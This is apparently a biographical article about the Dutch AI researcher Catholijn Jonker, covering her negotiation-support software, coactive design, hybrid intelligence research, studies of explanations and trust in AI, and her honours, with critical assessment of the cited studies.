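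Before building the software, Jonker and three colleagues investigated whether people would accept it, in a study published in 2011. They showed short films of five situations to 12 negotiation experts and 20 secondary-school students, and then surveyed 120 people online, using films or pictures of the same situations.

The experts thought such a tool would be more useful for preparation than during the negotiation itself, when a user would have to watch both a screen and a person. The students were critical, although the researchers had expected teenagers to be relaxed about using a device in front of other people. They worried that people would follow its advice blindly, and some thought it antisocial to use it in front of a boss.

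The survey respondents also disapproved of using the tool in an annual review with a boss, rating its acceptability at 3.06 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, clearly below the midpoint. They were most favourable to using it during a phone call, where the other party cannot see it, and while preparing on a train. The best predictor of whether people intended to use the tool was whether they thought those close to them would approve.

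No prototype existed, so respondents were reacting to an imagined product, and 102 of the 120 had university degrees. The low score for the annual review is also hard to interpret, because in that film the employee told her boss she was only taking notes, and some respondents objected to the lie.

In an interview with TU Delft around 2020, Jonker said that she could have let the Pocket Negotiator recommend "lying a little", which might have been useful strategically, but chose not to. This restricts only the software's advice, so users can still lie to the other party, and they do not have to reveal their preferences or say that they have help.

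The Pocket Negotiator took a long time to move from prototype to product. In 2017 Jonker and colleagues wrote that it had yet to prove itself in real negotiations, although several universities used it to train students. They thought a commercial version should specialise, for example in contract renewals for energy companies, and draw current prices from the internet. On an undated page, *Pocket negotiator*, TU Delft mentioned two interested parties and said a market-ready version could follow within a year.

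The spin-off company, WeGain, was founded in 2019, according to the company directory Craft. Jonker was lead scientist of its negotiation support system, according to her 2021 CV. TU Delft reported around 2020 that various customers were showing interest, and in 2022 that WeGain was still developing the technology into a product. Craft lists the company as active, with a platform for complex negotiations and mediation as well as coaching and training. None of these sources gives customer or sales figures, so it is unclear how widely people have used the software outside research and teaching.

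### Coactive design

Jonker also worked on teams of people and robots. With Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and four others, she published *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), on an approach called coactive design.

Coactive design starts with how the members of a human-robot team depend on each other during a task, whereas a common approach is to work out which tasks the robot can do alone and leave the rest to people. Suppose a robot has to close a valve in a smoke-filled building. It can reach the valve but sometimes mistakes a pipe joint for it. The operator can recognise the valve on camera but cannot go in. If the robot has to find the valve alone, one mistake can ruin the mission. If it instead marks the valve's likely position on the operator's screen, the operator can move the mark if it is wrong, and the robot can then close the right valve.

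The robot must therefore let its operator see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. Later work on coactive design made these three requirements explicit. A more independent robot can be a worse team member if the people around it can no longer follow or correct it. The Pocket Negotiator works similarly, since the user sees each suggested bid on the plot of possible deals and can change it.

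### Posts and honours

From September 2013 to January 2016 Jonker chaired the Dutch Network of Women Professors (LNVH), which regularly publishes a count of women professors at Dutch universities, including one in 2015. Her own argument appears on her current website, not in a document from those years. In *Empowering Humans with Hybrid Intelligence*, Jonker wrote that women are half the population but not half of science, and that a fair representation of women and other groups requires a change in academic culture. She argued that this would improve science, improve society and be fair. Jonker also spoke at the 2010 Lovelace Colloquium in Cardiff, a British event for women studying computing.

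In 2014 and 2015 she was interim head of the Design Engineering department in Delft's industrial design faculty, tasked with helping it through the aftermath of a reorganisation. From 2011 to 2014 she was also a research consultant for Almende, a Dutch research company.

Her LinkedIn CV lists her as general chair of the AAMAS conference in 2015. She co-edited the proceedings of the 2016 conference, in Singapore, so the CV may be a year early or refer to the preparations. Her page at Academia Europaea, a European society of scholars, dates her election to 2012 in the membership record but 2013 in the list of honours.

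The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) made Jonker a Fellow in 2015, and she joined its board the following year. She spent six months of 2016 on sabbatical as a visiting professor at ETH Zurich.

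## Explainable AI and hybrid intelligence: Delft and Leiden since 2017

In September 2017 Jonker took a second chair, a part-time one in Explainable AI at the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science. Explainable AI is the study of how an AI system can give reasons for its output that people can understand and check. According to TU Delft, in 2022 she was spending 80 percent of her time at Delft and 20 percent at Leiden. Around 2020 she told TU Delft that the Leiden post let her see connections with other disciplines in a way that was not possible in Delft. She considered such connections essential to her research on hybrid intelligence.

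She has since also returned to the Vrije Universiteit (VU). When she gave the keynote *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations* at a conference in September 2025, the organisers introduced her as a professor at Delft, Leiden and the VU, with Delft as her main affiliation. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026), a journal article and the latest dated record of her posts, lists the same three affiliations.

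### What counts as hybrid intelligence

On her website, Jonker defines hybrid intelligence as the combination of human and machine intelligence, "expanding human intellect instead of replacing it". Around 2020 she told TU Delft that mainstream AI had always focused on autonomous systems that replace people, and that she saw more potential in systems that work with them. She compared such a system to a sheepdog, which extends what a shepherd can do. The dog is faster than the shepherd and can turn a flock, but the shepherd knows where the sheep need to go. Her own dog was part of the inspiration. Rescue workers can use a dog's nose after a disaster only if they read the dog well, and she wondered whether people could learn to cooperate with AI that well.

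In September 2025 she explained more exactly what counts as hybrid intelligence in Hybrid Society's *Whose Values Shape AI?*, the first episode of a podcast she co-hosts. The presenter, Joshiya Mitsunaga, asked whether writing an email with ChatGPT qualifies. Jonker said it came close but did not, because in hybrid intelligence each side has to learn from the other. The user may think about the answer and improve the prompt, but she said the model is a tool like a hammer in that it learns nothing from the user and does not ask about the context first.

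By this test, chatbots and hybrid systems differ in degree. Some chatbots already meet part of her requirement because they store information about their users and ask follow-up questions.

Jonker argues for keeping people involved mainly because they know the context. Developers train a large language model on general data, which may contain little about the situation at hand. Enrico Liscio, a researcher who worked with her in Delft, gave an example in the same episode. After the first wave of COVID-19, about 30,000 people in the Netherlands answered a survey on which restrictions the government should relax first, and wrote some 60,000 explanations. This was too much for people to read, and the trade-offs were too new for an AI to interpret reliably. Liscio and his colleagues had people read a few hundred answers and name the values in them, while the AI chose which answers they saw. If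 a reader had just noted a concern about financial stability, the AI selected an answer about something else, such as loneliness.

A second example comes from the VU, where Selene Báez Santamaría built a conversational agent that remembers what people tell it. She described it in Hybrid Society's *What if AI has a True Purpose?* (March 2026). The agent stores each statement in a graph, a network of linked items, along with who said it and how certain they sounded. It then chooses its next question to serve a purpose set by the designer. It asks about gaps to make its knowledge more complete, asks about contradictions to make it more correct, or asks other people the same question to make it more diverse.

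Jonker valued the agent because it reports what people said, and who said it, without adding an opinion. If someone contradicts an earlier remark, it can ask which one they meant. The truth maintenance systems in her first papers also kept explicit records for handling contradictions, but they revised beliefs automatically, whereas this agent leaves that decision to people. This design limits the agent to what people have told it, and Báez Santamaría admitted that its language is less natural than ChatGPT's.

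### The two Gravitation grants

In 2019 the Dutch education ministry's Gravitation programme, which funds groups of leading researchers for ten years of fundamental research, awarded €19 million to *Hybrid Intelligence: Augmenting Human Intellect*. The VU was the main applicant, and TU Delft named the other partners as Delft, Leiden, Utrecht, Groningen and the University of Amsterdam, making six universities in all. In a presentation about five years into the hybrid intelligence programme, van Harmelen, a VU professor and Jonker's co-host on the podcast, counted seven universities and 50 faculty members. The first group of doctoral students and postdocs had 30 members and the second had 20, and the centre was about to hire 25 more.

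In her 2021 CV, Jonker called herself vice-coordinator of the grant. By June 2025, the University of Amsterdam introduced her as coordinator of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, which carries out the programme. One of its aims is to build systems that stay useful over a long period. Jonker said around 2020 that coaching software worked for a few weeks at most, and that keeping people engaged for longer would require knowledge from psychology.

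Van Harmelen cited two failed forecasts in his case against replacing people with machines. Geoffrey Hinton had said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. In 2015, Elon Musk had expected fully self-driving cars in about three years. Both were wrong about the timing, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates but weak evidence that machines will never do these jobs.

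Jonker was also a co-applicant for a second Gravitation grant in 2019, worth €18 million, for research on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. The programme covers robotics, synthetic biology, nanomedicine and neurotechnology as well as AI. Her interest in ethics had already led her to co-found the Delft Design for Values institute.

### Estimating what citizens value

Software that helps people pursue their own goals needs some idea of what they care about. In the Pocket Negotiator, users entered this themselves with sliders. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert, Jonker and a colleague tried to infer it from what people chose and how they explained their choices.

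The data came from Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the northern Netherlands that consulted the public on energy policy in April and May 2020. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as "the municipality takes the lead" and "inhabitants do it themselves". They could also explain each choice, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations. The study aimed to work out how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

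The simplest method uses only the points each person gave to the options. A value's score is the total points given to the options it is relevant to. The researchers counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the explanations for that option mentioned it. Cost-effectiveness met this threshold for all six options, so it scored 100 for every participant and came first, or tied for first, however they had divided their points.

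Other methods use a person's own explanations to correct the table. Suppose someone gives 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. Cost-effectiveness then scores 100 and self-determination 60. If the person explains the first choice only in terms of self-determination, the program stops counting cost-effectiveness for that option. Cost-effectiveness then drops to 40, below self-determination.

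This correction is based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. The values behind a choice should therefore appear in the explanation for it. But people do not always mention what they take for granted, and someone who never writes about cost may still reject an expensive plan.

To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The best combination of methods matched their judgements 2.64 times as often as using the points alone. Using the explanations alone worked almost as well as the best combination.

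Several features of the test make the figure of 2.64 less impressive. The evaluators compared only values that the methods had ranked differently, so the gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary pair of values. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both of them made, and the main result uses only those 122. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

The study also simulated a dialogue in which an AI asks people whether it has understood their explanations. The AI started with those whose points and explanations seemed to conflict most, assuming it had probably misread them. This worked no better than choosing people at random. The largest conflicts often came from people who had written very little, so conflict may be a poor way to choose whom to ask.

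In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), other researchers used the estimates to group participants around shared priorities, which could help a municipality choose different policies for different areas.

### Contesting decisions and trusting explanations

In *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (2024), Kuilman, Siebert and colleagues, including Jonker, proposed that people should be able to contest an AI system's decisions throughout its life. Designers have to decide in advance what the system should achieve and which circumstances matter, but the world changes and different people use the system for different purposes, so over time it meets their needs less well.

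Suppose a bank's software treats frequent changes of address as a sign of financial trouble. A trainee doctor who has moved between hospitals every year is refused a loan and objects. The software's designers learn from the objection that the reason for a move matters, and they can change the software to account for it. The article's argument is conceptual, and it reports no test of such a system. Contesting a decision also takes time and knowledge, so designers who rely on objections will hear less from people who have little of either.

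An explanation can help someone decide whether to object, but it can also lead them to trust a system more than they should. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (2024), Siddharth Mehrotra, Jonker and two colleagues tested explanations meant to produce appropriate trust, which roughly means relying on an agent when it is the better judge and not otherwise. They had 160 people estimate the calories on a plate of food with help from an AI agent. Some participants received explanations in which the agent was honest about its abilities, others were told how it reached its estimate, and others were warned about possible bias in its data or algorithm.

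Warnings about bias produced appropriate trust more often than the other explanations did. But participants' own sense of trust grew and recovered best when the agent was honest about its abilities. A designer who only asks users how much they trust a system could therefore choose an explanation that produces appropriate trust less often.

In 2025 Mehrotra, Jonker and their colleagues published a study of a higher-risk case than food photographs, predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. The participants were retired police officers and lay people. Explanations that combined text and images made the former officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions, and no type of explanation led to appropriate trust. This is discouraging for explainable AI, because knowing when to overrule a system matters most when the risks are high.

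### Do people and AI do better together?

In her September 2025 keynote, Jonker claimed that for knowledge-intensive work in changing contexts, hybrid intelligence "brings better solutions than AI or humans could do by themselves". The broadest test of such claims so far is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

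Combining people with AI tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For example, if an AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, a doctor who corrects four of its errors but overrules seven of its correct answers lowers the total to 87. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, such as text.

This is a problem for hybrid intelligence as a general programme, because AI systems have improved greatly since those experiments and now outperform people at more tasks. But Jonker makes a narrower claim, about changing contexts, where people are likely to know something the AI does not and so might be expected to contribute.

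She could also reply that most of the experiments did not involve hybrid intelligence as she defines it. Typically, a person saw an AI's advice and then decided, and the AI learned nothing from the person. That objection is fair, but it means the review can't support her claim either. To test her claim, researchers would have to compare the person alone and the AI alone with a system in which both learn, over a period long enough for the learning to matter.

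Dell'Anna and colleagues in the programme, including Jonker, acknowledged in 2026 that the field lacked systematic models for designing and evaluating hybrid intelligence, and that discussions focused on the technology and neglected the team as a whole. They took what they called initial steps towards such models, starting from the qualities of good human teams. This work may eventually show how to measure whether a team of people and AI works well, but it does not yet show that such teams outperform their best member.

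### Public views on AI

Jonker's motto is "Met machines meer mens", or "More human with machines". In an interview with TU Delft around 2020, she warned against doing things just because they are possible, since a technology is very difficult to remove once people have introduced it. Her example was asbestos, which has remained a problem for decades.

She also described a dilemma she sometimes thinks about: whether AI that makes everything easier would make people lazier, and whether this would ultimately become part of our DNA. The first possibility is easier to defend than the second, because people can lose a skill within years, while genetic change takes many generations.

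She expected new jobs to replace those that disappeared, as had happened throughout history, and thought only the pace was new. She added that many people would suffer and that AI might help them find other work. The pace could matter more than she implied, because people need time to retrain.

In the same interview she said an AI research assistant that deserved co-author credit was "still quite some way off", but by October 2025 OpenAI was aiming to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026.

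Since the arrival of large language models, she has often talked about how to combine them with other tools. In May 2025 she spoke to technology managers about using AI in software development at SIGNAL ’25, an event in Amsterdam. According to *Lecture at SIGNAL ’25* on her website, she advised them to use hybrid intelligence to supply missing context and to monitor and adjust the machine learning in their organisations.

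The following month she gave an online talk on negotiation for the University of Amsterdam. She proposed combining a language model with a dedicated negotiation support system, so that users can see how good each offer is for them and an estimate of how good it is for the other party. For example, the language model could read an emailed offer and draft a reply, while the support system calculates a score for each that the user can check.

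In the September 2025 podcast she called for meaningful human control, meaning that people can intervene when an AI does something they disagree with. She agreed that a system that learns people's values is open to abuse, but thought it could also do more good. She said AI could not yet set its own goals in life as people do, partly because it is not embedded in society in the same way, so in the end people always tell it what to do. She did not want to build an artificial twin of the human brain. She also warned that models reproduce stereotypes from their data, such as lawyers always being men in suits, and that people unaffected by these stereotypes may not notice them.

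By March 2026 she was describing AI as an amplifier. A tool that remembers what everyone said can help a group that wants to solve a problem together, but people who already distrust each other can use it to catch one another out. She supported regulation and mentioned the EU's AI Act. In mental health support and dementia care, she wanted AI to support human caregivers, not replace them. She cautioned against treating chatbots as human, and counted thanking ChatGPT as a mild example of this.

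Jonker has no known public position on catastrophic AI risk.

### Posts and honours

In 2021 Jonker was still on the board of EurAI and was president of both IFAAMAS, the international foundation behind the AAMAS conference, and the ICT Research Platform Netherlands. Her term at IFAAMAS had ended by February 2024. She is also a principal investigator at the Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Metropolitan Solutions, which works on urban problems.

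In 2022 she became a Knight of the Order of the Netherlands Lion. TU Delft said the honour recognised how she used her expertise to embed AI in society as a researcher, teacher and "connector". The university also praised her long campaign for equal numbers of men and women in scientific posts, and noted that she had helped supervise 25 doctoral students over the previous twenty years.

The Netherlands Academy of Engineering elected her one of its 62 founding fellows in 2023, according to *Elected Founding Fellow of the Netherlands Academy of Engineering* on her website. In February 2024 she won the Autonomous Agents Research Award from ACM SIGAI, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery. In SIGAI's *Catholijn Jonker (2024 Autonomous Agents Research Award)*, the committee called her a leader in human-machine interaction, particularly for modelling the thinking involved in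 negotiation and teamwork. It also cited the negotiation competition, her work on hybrid intelligence and responsible AI, and her efforts to promote women in academic positions.

In her 2024 AAMAS award lecture, "Augmenting Human Intellect in Negotiation", she argued that as AI becomes more capable, researchers also have to change how they evaluate negotiating agents.
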